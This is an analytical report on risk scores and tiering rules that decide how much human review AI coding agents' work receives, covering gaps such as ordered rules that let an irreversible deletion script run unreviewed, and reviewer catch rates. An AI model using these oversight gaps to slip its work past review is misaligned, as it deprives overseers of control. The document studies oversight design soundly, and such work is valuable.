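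The governance term is also odd because it depends on the system's legal class, mainly under the EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. A high-risk system gets 1.0, a limited-risk system 0.75 and a minimal-risk system 0.6. The context term rises with legal class as well. Lawmakers put systems in the high-risk class largely because of the harm they could do, which the impact rating already covers, so the score can count the same harm three times. A bank also couldn't use the score as independent evidence that a system deserves its legal class, because the class helped to produce the score.

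Better governance can raise a system's risk score. *CORTEX* suggests a governance value of 0.80 to 0.90 for a system whose owners emphasise clear responsibility for risk, and 0.85 to 0.95 for one with robust governance across its whole life cycle. The term has a positive weight, so a firm that improves its governance from the first level to the second can raise the score. The term may be meant to measure how much oversight a system needs, but the suggested values also depend on how much it has.

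Part of the design comes from CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS combines sub-scores for features of the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, how complex the attack is, and whether the attack requires a user to act. *CORTEX* treats this structure as a useful precedent for scores that auditors can check, but notes that CVSS can't account for risks specific to AI.

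### Products, multipliers and caps

Multiplying likelihood by impact makes sense when both are real quantities, because the product is the expected loss. For example, a 2% chance of losing £1 million is an expected loss of £20,000. Many scores are calculated the same way, but with ratings in place of probabilities and pounds.

*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026) defines the risk of a decision as impact × (1 − confidence), with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Confidence here means the strength of the evidence for the decision, including the quality of the data and the authority of the sources. Under this formula, a high-impact decision based on strong evidence (impact 0.9, confidence 0.9) has the same risk score, 0.09, as a low-impact decision based on weak evidence (impact 0.1, confidence 0.1).

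For this reason, Sarker automates a decision only if confidence is high enough, the product is low enough, the sources have enough authority, and impact is below its own limit. If the impact limit were 0.5, the grave decision would go to a person despite its low product. The trivial decision would probably fail the confidence test.

When ratings are multiplied together, a single 0 makes the product 0. Another of Sarker's formulas, the Legacy Score, measures how well an institution will keep making good decisions after the people who designed its systems have left. It multiplies six strengths, such as governance and human oversight, takes the sixth root, and then subtracts a deduction for unresolved risks. An institution with a complete lack of human oversight therefore scores 0 overall, even if its record-keeping is excellent.

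Letting a single 0 reduce the whole score to 0 is cautious when high ratings are good, but unsafe in a risk score, where high ratings are bad. A likelihood of 0 would then give a score of 0 however large the impact. The bank's scales avoid this problem by starting at 1.

*Recursive Governance* combines a product with a sum. It multiplies an agent's impact (1 to 10) by its autonomy (1 to 5), and adds a score for the tools the agent can use:

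risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score

Each tool adds from 0.5 points, if it only reads internal data, to 5 points, if it can do something irreversible such as send a wire transfer. Tools can add at most 20 points in total, so the highest possible risk score is 38. An agent reaches the middle tier at 15.2 and the top tier at 28.5.

The cap prevents an agent from scoring high just because it has many tools. One agent in the paper's simulated inventory indexes documents and has 60 read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy level of 1. If the formula simply added the tool points to the product, this harmless agent would score 32, above the agent that values collateral (29) and the one that sends alerts about breached limits (30.5). With the weights and the cap, it scores 9.2 and stays in the lowest tier.

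Greater tool breadth alone can raise an agent's tier, although the paper claims to prove that it can't. Its argument shows only that the tool term adds at most 8 points, which isn't enough by itself to reach the middle tier. Suppose an agent has an impact of 5, an autonomy level of 4 and no tools. Its risk is 12, which puts it in the lowest tier. If its owners add 20 harmless, read-only tools and change nothing else, its tool score becomes 10 and its risk rises to 16, which puts it in the middle tier.

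Many agents in the paper's own inventory are near a tier boundary. Of the ten agents in the top two tiers, seven would drop a tier without the tool term. Some of those seven have dangerous tools and probably deserve the higher tier, but the tool term clearly affects tier placement more than the claim suggests.

Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, use only multiplication. Their scheme covers AI agents in drug development, and several of them work for the drug company AstraZeneca. A rater first places the agent on a ladder from 1 (looks up information) to 10 (changes its own decision rules as it learns). The ladder counts what the agent could do if its controls failed, as well as what it normally does. The rater then applies three multipliers:

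risk = base risk × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

Reversibility and transparency are each rated 1.0, 1.25 or 1.5, with higher numbers for actions that are harder to undo and reasoning that is harder to follow. Patient impact is rated 1.0 if there is none, 1.25 if it is indirect, 1.5 if the agent affects who can join a trial, and 3.0 if the agent affects direct patient care or safety. A score below 5 is low, below 10 moderate, below 20 high, below 35 very high, and above 35 critical.

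In one of their examples, an agent plans and carries out an analysis of how common a disease is and how doctors treat it. Its base risk is 8 because it pursues a goal through many steps. Its results are easy to reject and its work is easy to follow, so both multipliers are 1.0. The analysis might indirectly affect patients through the company's later plans, so the last multiplier is 1.25. The score is 8 × 1.0 × 1.0 × 1.25 = 10, which only just counts as high. A rater who saw no plausible effect on patients would get 8, which is moderate.

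Burugupalli and colleagues describe the multipliers as illustrative and chose them to spread cases across the categories. This is reasonable for demonstrating a method, but it means a score of 20 doesn't represent twice the expected harm of a score of 10.

### Maximum rules and floor rules

A formula can produce an unacceptable score when one factor alone should decide the result. In *Recursive Governance*, an agent at autonomy level 1, where a person approves every action, can score at most 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14. This keeps it in the lowest tier even if it has the highest impact rating and a full set of dangerous tools, which is acceptable only if the person really reads each action.

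A *floor rule* prevents this by setting a minimum tier when one factor is severe, whatever the other ratings are. The organisation calculates the score and finds its tier as usual, then uses the floor if the floor is higher.

Burugupalli and colleagues add three minimum risk levels for agents that affect patients. An agent that affects who can join a trial is at least high risk. An agent that affects direct patient care is at least very high risk, and it is critical risk if it also has a base risk of 7 or more, which means that it acts without waiting for a person.

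For example, an agent might summarise documents for use in direct patient care. Summarising has a base risk of 2, so if the agent's work is easy to undo and to follow, the formula gives 2 × 3 = 6, or moderate. The floor raises this by two categories to very high. The higher rating seems right, because a summary that leaves out an allergy could kill a patient.

However, floors can cause large jumps in the risk category. An agent that only looks up information has a base risk of 1. If its effect on patients is indirect, it scores 1.25 and its risk is low. If a rater decides that it affects who can join a trial, it scores 1.5, which would still be low, but the floor makes it high. One judgement about wording then raises the risk by two categories, and the formula has little effect on the result. An organisation that uses floors should therefore write down exactly what triggers each one, with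 examples of cases that do and don't trigger it.

If the bank only multiplies the ratings, the credit threshold scores 25 and ranks below a change to some wording. The bank could fix this by putting anything with an impact of 5 in at least the second-highest tier, which would not affect the other three artifacts.

Adding a floor for every factor turns the scheme into a maximum rule, where the highest rating sets the score. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* is close to this. Raters score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how much damage it could do, whether people can reverse its actions and how sensitive its data is. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, and so does the highest of the five autonomy levels, where the user can only watch the agent or switch it off.

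This rule puts the unattended agent that deletes bank records in the top tier, whereas the Agency-Risk Index puts it in the second-lowest of four. But the rule also puts an equally autonomous agent in the top tier if it only reads public weather reports.

The framework also averages the twelve scores, but under the published rules the average never changes an agent's tier. The stated purpose of the average is to help separate medium risk from low. An agent is medium risk if its highest score is 2 or if its average is at least 1.5. Because every score is a whole number, the average can reach 1.5 only if at least one score is 2 or more, and in that case the highest score has already determined the tier.

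A maximum rule becomes less useful as the number of factors grows. If an agent had a 10% chance of getting a 3 on each of twelve dimensions, and the dimensions were independent, about 72% of agents would end up in the top tier. In practice, the dimensions probably overlap, which would lower the share. An agent with access to many systems, for example, is also likely to see sensitive data. But some quite ordinary features earn a 3, including long-term memory and access to regulated data. A bank may find that nearly every agent it uses is in the top tier, so it is back to checking everything with equal care.

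### Ordered rules, and why the order matters

Kang's Oversight Classification Model has no score at all. Software looks at four features of a coding task: whether it affects a "strategic" function, meaning one for which the regulator requires human oversight; how close it is to customers; whether the bank can undo it without harming them; and how sensitive its data is. The software also estimates how confident it is about these features. It then goes through the following rules and stops at the first one that applies:

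1. If the task affects a strategic function, it goes in Tier 1.
2. If it directly affects customer-facing systems, it goes in Tier 2.
3. If it indirectly supports such systems, and either involves personal data or is irreversible, it goes in Tier 2.
4. If the software's confidence is below a set threshold, the task goes in Tier 1.
5. If the code is one step from a strategic function on the dependency map, it goes in Tier 1. If it is further away but still connected, it goes in Tier 2.
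6. Anything else goes in Tier 3.

In Tier 1, the strictest, a person approves the agent's plan before the agent writes any code, and also approves the release. In Tier 2, a person approves only the release. In Tier 3, nobody reviews the work unless monitoring finds a problem.

An ordered list has the advantage of giving every decision one reason, which the bank can show to an auditor. It also always puts a strategic function in the strictest tier, provided the software recognises it, whereas averaging could let reassuring ratings lower the tier.

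Kang states three theorems about the model. Totality means every task gets exactly one tier, which the last rule guarantees. Monotonicity means raising any of the four risk features never reduces oversight. Fail-safety means a task never gets too little oversight if the software has correct information or detects that its information is uncertain. The order of the rules breaks both monotonicity and fail-safety.

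If a task is internal and the software's confidence is low, rules 1 to 3 don't apply and rule 4 puts the task in Tier 1. If the task directly affects customers and the software's confidence is just as low, rule 2 puts it in Tier 2. The

 task that affects customers therefore gets less oversight, even though it is supposed to count as higher risk.

This could matter at the bank, because the Bank of Thailand's policy on AI, which Kang uses as the main test of the model, treats the approval of transfers as a strategic function. Suppose an agent's change to the transfer screen also alters the check that approves each transfer, but the software mistakenly labels the change non-strategic, with low confidence. The change belongs in Tier 1, but rule 2 puts it in Tier 2 before the low confidence can have any effect. The argument for fail-safety depends on low confidence always leading to Tier 1, which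 is only true of tasks that reach rule 4.

The dependency check has the same fault, even when the software's confidence is at its maximum. Internal code one step from a strategic function goes in Tier 1 under rule 5, but customer-facing code equally close to the same function stops at rule 2 and goes in Tier 2.

These mistakes are less serious because a person still approves the release in Tier 2. But the bank loses the chance to reject a bad plan before the agent carries it out.

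The deletion script shows a worse gap in the rules. It is internal and doesn't affect a strategic function, but it handles personal data and nobody can undo it. Rule 3 covers irreversible work and personal data only for tasks that support customer-facing systems. If the software's confidence is high and the dependency map shows no link to a strategic function, the script defaults to Tier 3 and runs with no human check. Kang says Tier 3 is for tasks whose features all indicate low impact, so the rules don't match that description.

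The bank could easily fix the order by moving the confidence check and the one-step dependency check to right after rule 1. Oversight would then never fall as a task moved closer to customers, and every task with a low confidence rating from the software would get the strictest tier.

This would send more work to the slowest tier, but it might not slow the bank much overall. In Kang's central scenario, which rests on estimates rather than measurements, 70% of tasks are in Tier 3 and keep 98% of the speed of ungoverned work, 20% are in Tier 2 and keep 85%, and 10% are in Tier 1 and keep 55%. Overall, the bank keeps 91.1% of its speed. If half of the Tier 2 tasks moved to Tier 1, it would keep 88.1%.

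The deletion script would need another rule, such as a minimum of Tier 2 for anything irreversible. The bank could then check the whole list with a short program that runs every combination and reports each case in which a riskier task gets less oversight. The four features have 54 combinations, or 324 once the confidence check and the three possible results of the dependency check are included.

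## How does a score decide how much oversight an artifact gets?

A score affects oversight only once an organisation has chosen cut-offs between tiers and written down what each tier requires. The bank's five ratings add up to 6 for the log message, 12 for the transfer screen, 13 for the credit threshold and 17 for the deletion script. If the middle tier starts at 10 and the top tier at 16, only the script reaches the top tier. If the top tier starts at 13 instead, the credit threshold reaches it too.

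Published cut-offs often have little justification. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes rating a system from 1 to 3 on autonomy, reversibility, blast radius (how far damage could spread) and how fast its decision rules change, then taking a weighted average. Certain controls become mandatory at 2.5, a threshold the paper calls provisional. With equal weights, a system rated 3 (the riskiest) for autonomy and reversibility, 2 for blast radius and 1 for rule changes averages 2.25, so those controls are not mandatory for it.

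Kang suggests a trial period in "shadow mode". The software assigns a tier to each task but nobody acts on it, and staff compare the tiers with their own judgement. This would expose silly cut-offs before they do damage, although it can't show that the staff are right.

### What each tier requires

Koch (2026), in *Agentic Agile-V*, gives one of the more concrete lists of controls for work by coding agents:

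| Level | Typical work | Evidence required | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Throwaway prototypes, draft scripts | A quick trial run, with no passwords for live systems | Review is optional |
| R1 | Documentation, small tidy-ups | Targeted tests, automatic code checks, a summary of the changes | Normal code review |
| R2 | New features, bug fixes, database migrations | Tests that old functions still work, security checks, a plan for undoing the change | A reviewer must approve |
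| R3 | Payments, security, medical or safety-related work | Requirements linked to tests, independent tests, simulation or formal proof where it applies, an audit record | Explicit sign-off before release |

The evidence can matter as much as the reviewer. The deletion script is most like a database migration, so it would need a plan for undoing the change. If the backups can't restore the records, nobody can write that plan, and the script can't go ahead.

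Koch has people review even routine changes, whereas Kang's lowest tier relies on monitoring for them. All three of Kang's tiers require monitoring records and a log of how the software classified the task, in addition to the trace, test results and security scans. The middle tier adds the reviewer's name and a signed approval to release. The top tier also records the time of the review, the reviewer's reasons, and any changes to the agent's plan. These extra records give an auditor some chance of telling a real review from an approval given without thought.

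The timing of a review matters too. In *The Spec Growth Engine*, Grabowski (2026) chooses among three gates based on how far a mistake could spread and how easily someone could undo it. At a hard gate, a person approves the change before it joins the shared codebase. At a soft gate, the agent goes ahead and a person reviews the change later. At an automatic gate, software decides alone. A soft gate suits a change that is easy to reverse, but it would be useless for the deletion script, because the records would be gone before anyone reviewed it.

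Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, also argue for checkpoints just before consequential steps that are hard to reverse. They examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Of these, 40 clearly described the agents' use of tools, but only 6 clearly described where checkpoints were placed, and only 2 how to recover from a mistake. Developers may have controls they don't publish, so this is evidence about disclosure more than practice.

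### Who can change a tier

It makes sense to let almost anyone raise an artifact's tier but only a few people lower it. In Grabowski's scheme, agents can propose changes to the system's structure, but only a human architect can approve consequential changes or grant exceptions. Kang forbids agents from approving their own work and requires compliance staff to consent before a type of task moves to a less strict tier.

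That demotion also requires at least 20 clean deployments in a row, no anomalies, and a rejection rate below 5%. Promotion to a stricter tier is immediate. The triggers are a wider scope, a new strategic dependency, a monitoring anomaly, a security incident, and a change in regulation.

This asymmetry is reasonable because a tier that is too strict wastes time, while one that is too lax can let records be lost. But 20 clean deployments are weak evidence. If 10% of deployments were faulty, 20 in a row would still be clean about 12% of the time. After 20 clean deployments, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 14%, and getting it below 1% takes 299 clean deployments. A deployment can also look clean because its faults take years to appear, as they would with a bad credit threshold.

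A low rejection rate is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the work is good or that reviewers have stopped reading it. Kang recommends tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers change anything. Including both measures in the demotion rule would be sensible.

Kang estimates that the three tiers together preserve 84–97% of the speed of ungoverned coding agents, with a central figure of 91.1%. These figures come from a model, not from measurement. In the most pessimistic case, 15% of tasks are in the top tier and keep 45% of their speed.

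The model probably overstates the result even on its own assumptions, because it averages speeds instead of times. A car that drives half its route at 100 km/h and half at 50 km/h averages 67 km/h, though the mean of the two speeds is 75. If all tasks would take equally long without governance and the team does them one after another, Kang's figures imply that the team keeps 78–96% of its speed.

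### When a review pays

A cut-off stands in for a cost-benefit calculation. Reviewing an artifact pays when:

chance of error × harm × chance that review catches the error > cost of review

Suppose an artifact has a 2% chance of containing an error that would cost $50,000. A $200 review would catch that error 60% of the time, so it prevents an average loss of 0.02 × $50,000 × 0.6 = $600 and is worth doing. If the error would cost only $100, the same review prevents an average loss of $1.20. At these rates, the review breaks even when the error would cost about $16,700.

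This calculation needs probabilities and dollar amounts, and a heuristic score provides neither. The deletion script's score of 17 doesn't show whether a $200 review is worthwhile, or whether the top tier should start at 16 or 13. Rating scales that describe their levels with numbers help a little. If the raters know only that the chance of error is between 1% and 5%, the review in the example is worth between $300 and $1,500, which is more than it costs across the whole range. But if they know only that the harm is between $5,000 and $500,000, a review at a 2% chance of error is worth between $60 and $6,000, so the calculation can't show whether it is worth the $200.

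*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses similar reasoning to work out how long someone should spend checking. In the model, a mistake takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it is missed. If there is a mistake, the first minute of checking has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding it, which saves 590 minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than 0.85% of the time (5 ÷ 590).

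Above that rate, a worker who knows the true error rate and checks for the ideal time lets mistakes through in 0.85% of tasks, however good the AI is. A better AI only shortens the ideal check, from about 16 minutes when the AI is wrong 20% of the time to about 9 minutes when it is wrong 5% of the time. Making mistakes quicker to find does reduce how many escape. If the average time to find a mistake falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, the share of tasks with an escaped mistake falls by half.

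These exact results depend on a simple assumption about how people find mistakes, and Lijo shows that the escape rate changes under other assumptions. The advice on misplaced trust seems more robust. A worker who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is can save about 12 minutes per task on checking but lose 33.5 minutes overall, because someone has to deal with the extra mistakes. A worker who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only 7 minutes. So a likelihood rating that is too high usually wastes less time than one that is too low.

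A tier label could create misplaced trust. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked short financial briefs that another AI had drafted. When the prompt understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief than when the prompt gave the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment tested one AI model and no people, but a label such as "low risk" might well have a similar effect on a busy engineer.

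### How many mistakes reviewers catch

The 60% catch rate in the example is generous compared with recent results. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible test in two, and passed the visible tests but contained a hidden mistake in the other two. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of 71 hidden mistakes, or 39%.

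Participants were also confident when they were wrong, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they missed the mistake. A reviewer's high confidence is therefore poor evidence that the review worked. Time spent was a better sign. Participants took 10.8 minutes on average when they caught the mistake and 5.8 when they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on fixing it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

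A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had failed a test, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the mistake. The samples are small, and overall participants did about equally well before and after seeing a failure. If the pattern is real, the bank would have to insert test faults often to keep its reviewers alert.

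Most participants were intermediate programmers working on unfamiliar code. Professional reviewers who know the codebase might do better, but they have to read much longer changes.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 technology workers. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common fault was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which happened six times and was noticed by only three participants.

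The third study tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one, a negligible difference in a study this small. They did find errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. Tidier records could therefore increase a reviewer's confidence without making the artifact safer.

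The review calculation counts an error as caught only if somebody fixes it, because reviewers don't always act on the errors they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos flagged 44% of planted errors, along with 10% of correct ratings. They flagged 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. Even when they spotted a problem, they seldom revised their own ratings.

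Reviewers can also be useful without catching most errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports three experiments in which the human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors. The agents found many of the others through code and logs, so these figures don't measure what a person would catch alone. The human added a check on whether the results made physical sense.

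With a catch rate of 39%, the $200 review in the example still prevents an average loss of $390, so it is worth its cost. But an average loss of $610 gets past the reviewer, so the bank shouldn't treat the artifact as safe just because someone has read it. With a catch rate of 12%, the review prevents an average loss of only $120 and is no longer worth its cost.

### Work that is hard to check

When an artifact is hard to verify, errors escape more easily, which makes it riskier and strengthens the case for review. But extra human reading also catches fewer of those errors, so each review is less useful.

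Suppose the credit threshold also has a 2% chance of an error that would cost $50,000, but an expert who reads it would catch only 10% of such errors. The review would cost $200 and prevent an average loss of $100. A second, independent expert would raise the catch rate to 19%, preventing another $90 of loss for another $200. Yet under the score, artifacts that are harder to check get more oversight. If higher tiers add only more reading, the bank will send its experts to the artifacts where they help least.

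The bank has better options for this kind of work:

- It could build better tests, such as a fuller trial of the new threshold on past loans.
- It could release the work in stages. The bank might apply the new threshold to 5% of applicants first, although it would have to wait for repayment data. The deletion script could move records to a holding area for 90 days before deleting them, which would make most mistakes reversible.
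- It could give the agent less autonomy. The agent might analyse the loan data while the credit committee chooses the number, so that people form a view before they see a finished answer.

*Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes a "governance gradient", in which the agent may do more without a person as automatic validators (scripts that check the work against the organisation's standards) cover more of the work. This rule is sensible if the validators are good. Bakal's survey of 67 engineers at Yahoo found that they felt more productive and saved time, but it didn't measure whether fewer faults reached users.

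AI reviewers are another possible remedy. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The worst system caught 30 errors, the best caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which would probably also increase when systems are combined.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because the systems share blind spots. Litvak's results suggest that the overlap is only partial. But the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from the paper. That blind spot would be worrying at the bank, because the worst fault in its deletion script might be a missing rule, such as one that protects records in a legal dispute.

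### Autonomy as a rating and as a control

Autonomy level is awkward to score because it helps set the tier, and the tier may then change the autonomy level. Suppose the bank adds autonomy to its sum and starts the top tier at 20. The deletion script scores 17 on the other factors and 5 for autonomy, so its total of 22 puts it in the top tier. That tier requires a person to approve every step, which lowers the autonomy rating to 1 and the total to 18. The script then moves to the middle tier, where nobody approves the steps, so its autonomy rating returns to 5 and its total to 22.

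To avoid this problem, the bank should choose the tier from inherent risk, as with the likelihood rating, and rate autonomy by how the team proposes to run the agent. After adding the controls, it should estimate the residual risk and use that figure only to decide whether the work can go ahead. In the earlier example, the expected loss is $1,000 before review and $610 after a review that catches 39% of errors. If the bank will accept no more than $300, it has to add a better test or limit the damage errors can do.

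A scheme avoids the loop if its controls don't change the rating that determines them. In the index by Wang and colleagues, a more autonomous agent gets more frequent monitoring, but monitoring doesn't change how many steps the agent can carry out by itself.

### When most work reaches the top tier

The highest oversight tiers tend to fill first because scoring a harmless artifact too high wastes an hour of someone else's time, while a rater who scores a harmful one too low may have to explain it to a regulator. Rules that move work up a tier immediately but down slowly have the same effect.

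A tier that catches most artifacts gives reviewers little help in finding the harmful ones. Suppose 1% of the bank's artifacts are harmful. If the top tier holds 90% of all artifacts, then at most 1.1% of the work in it is harmful, even if it includes every harmful artifact. A reviewer who picks from that tier does hardly better than one who picks at random. In the earlier illustration of Meta's model, which flagged only 10% of changes, the harmful share of flagged changes was 6%.

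When a tier fills up, reviewers also have less time for each artifact. A reviewer with five hours a day can spend 15 minutes on each of 20 artifacts, but only 3 minutes on each of 100. Reviewers may also start approving artifacts automatically. Shi and DiFranzo argue that constant approval requests produce habit, fatigue and superficial consent.

A team with a deadline, on the other hand, has an incentive to score its own work low, much like the incentive Catalini and colleagues describe for firms. They argue from an economic model that when work is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, it becomes rational for a firm to deploy it unverified, because other people bear part of the harm. The bank's top tier could therefore fill with harmless work from cautious teams, while hurried teams score their dangerous work into lower tiers.

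One way to set the top cut-off is by review capacity. If the reviewers can read 20 artifacts properly each day, the top tier should usually contain about 20. This shouldn't be a strict quota, because on a day with more than 20 dangerous artifacts, the extra ones would go through unread. They should wait for review instead. If the queue keeps growing, the bank needs more reviewers, better tests or less work from its agents.

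### Fixed tiers or continuous scales?

In *Towards Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) argue that fixed tiers are too rigid for AI systems that keep changing. They would place each system on three continuous scales: how much authority it has over decisions, how independently it works, and who answers for its mistakes. Regulators or firms would track how a system moves along these scales and adjust the cut-offs as evidence accumulates. A fixed category could miss changes like those in their example of an emergency-dispatch system. People make most of the decisions at first, but as the city relies on the system more, it acts more independently in real time, and responsibility spreads across dispatchers, developers and city managers.

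The bank's tiers have a similar weakness. The top tier starts at 16, so an artifact that scores 16 gets the same controls as one that scores 25, but different controls from one that scores 15. A team can also avoid the top tier by arguing one rating down by a point.

With a continuous score, someone still has to make a yes-or-no decision about running the deletion script. Engin and Hand accept this and say that categories remain essential for making decisions. They point out that body mass index is continuous but doctors use cut-offs at 25 and 30. They also concede that rules that change too quickly create confusion.

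Credit scoring is another of their examples. Lenders move their cut-offs as the economy and their appetite for risk change, but they can see which borrowers repaid. A bank that scores its artifacts heuristically may have too few recorded failures to know which way to move a cut-off, and a manager whose project is late has a reason to raise it.

Continuous scales therefore seem more useful for noticing change than for deciding who must approve an artifact. The bank could keep its tiers but also store every rating, and reassess an artifact whenever one rating rises by two points or more. Suppose the exchange-rate file started with a 1 on all five factors, totalling 5. When the payments team begins to rely on it, its criticality rises to 5 and its total to 9. The middle tier starts at 10, so the total alone would not prompt a reassessment.

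## What do safety standards, regulators and companies already require?

Engineers were matching the amount of checking to a rating long before AI agents wrote code. Most schemes in force today rate a whole system or one of its functions, but the bank wants to rate single artifacts, so it can reuse the schemes' reasoning more easily than their cut-offs.

### Military software: severity and control

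The closest ancestor of a score built on criticality and autonomy is the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a system-safety standard from 2012. Its current edition is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). An engineer starts with a hazard, such as a missile launching by accident, and rates how severe the mishap would be and how much control the software has over it. A table then gives a software criticality index, on which 1 is the most critical:

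| Control that the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing can intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: someone or something else must complete the command | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: the software only informs decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
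| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

No sum or product of the row and column numbers reproduces this table. Autonomous control over a marginal mishap (row 1, column 3) gives an index of 3, while semi-autonomous control over a critical one (row 2, column 2) gives 2, although both pairs add up to 4. The committee could set each of the 20 cells by judgement, but that would not be practical for the thousands of cells that the bank's factors would need.

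The index sets a level of rigour. LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, describes this as the minimum set of tasks for assessing the software. At index 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At 2 they can leave out the code analysis, and at 3 the design analysis as well. At 4 they run only safety tests, and at 5 they do no safety-specific work.

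The standard covers deaths, injuries and damage to equipment or the environment, so the bank would need its own severity scale. Suppose that scale rates the loss of customer records as critical. If the deletion script runs overnight with nothing to stop it, its index is 1 and somebody has to analyse the code. If an independent check must complete each deletion, the index is 3 and nobody has to analyse the design or the code.

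That is a large concession for one safeguard. The "redundant" row is meant for independent protection that works even when the software fails. An engineer who clicks "approve" without reading shouldn't qualify, and even one who reads carefully may miss too much to qualify.

### Why the standard leaves out failure probabilities

For hardware, *MIL-STD-882E* combines severity with probability. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from the records of many similar pumps. For software, the standard replaces probability with the software's degree of control. According to the passage LDRA quotes, software is generally application-specific, and its reliability "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware".

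The reasoning is that a new program has its own faults, which the records of other programs don't reveal. Software also doesn't wear out. A date fault in the deletion script causes a failure every time a certain kind of date comes up and never otherwise, so the failure rate depends on the data as much as on the script. Showing by testing alone that failures are very rare also takes an impractical number of tests.

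This argument is weaker for log edits because the bank has a long record to estimate from, so the military approach suits the deletion script better than log edits.

Engineers use the results of the required tasks, not the index itself, to reassess a hazard's risk. If a team doesn't complete the tasks, the hazard gets a default risk level from the index: high for 1, serious for 2, medium for 3 and low for 4. Missing evidence therefore counts against the software. The bank could copy this rule by keeping an artifact at its original risk rating until the reviewer's evidence is on file.

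The names of the levels don't carry over as well from one site to another. The Air Force's local rules for its Arnold test complex merge the standard's medium and low system risks into one "low" category and let a squadron's commander or director approve risks in it. An auditor comparing "low" risks at two sites would have to know which table each site uses.

### Aircraft and cars

DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, sets five levels according to how bad a failure would be. At level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, the developer must meet 71 objectives, 30 of them with independence, which means that someone other than the author checks the work. Level D, where the effects would be minor, has 26 objectives, 2 of them with independence, and level E has no objectives.

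The meaning of independence is less clear when an AI agent is the author. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) tested AI verifiers on three small services with 46 planted faults. A verifier that started in a fresh context, without the builder's conversation or tests, detected more of the faults than the builder's own tests did. Using a verifier from a different AI company didn't add any detections. If this holds more widely, the bank could get much of the benefit of independence cheaply by giving a new session of the same model the specification but not the original agent's work.

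The study is small, the verifiers sometimes wrote tests that rejected correct behaviour, and two sessions of the same model may still share blind spots. Sion and April recommend a report on each requirement, with a list of what nobody has verified, and leave the release decision to a person. They avoid a single trust score because they see no empirical basis for combining such different kinds of evidence.

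ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in cars, rates three factors for each hazardous event:

- Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that are life-threatening or fatal.
- Exposure runs from E1 to E4, and rates how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous.
- Controllability runs from C1 to C3, and rates how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm.

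A table turns the ratings into a safety level from A to D, where D is the strictest. The table happens to give the same result as adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. For example, an unwanted burst of full braking on a motorway might be rated S3, E4 and C3, which adds up to 10 and gives level D. If the same failure could only happen in a very rare situation (E1), the total would be 7 and the level A.

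Exposure differs from the likelihood rating in the bank's score because it measures how often a situation arises, such as driving on a motorway, rather than how likely a fault is. None of the three standards uses the chance that the software is wrong to set the level of rigour. In effect, the level depends on what would follow if the software were wrong. Where the bank has no error records, it can likewise leave likelihood out and rely on impact, autonomy and a floor rule.

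### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canadian federal departments have to score any system that makes or supports administrative decisions, such as who receives a benefit. They use the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a public questionnaire that supports the government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The version of May 2026 has 65 questions about risk:

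| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
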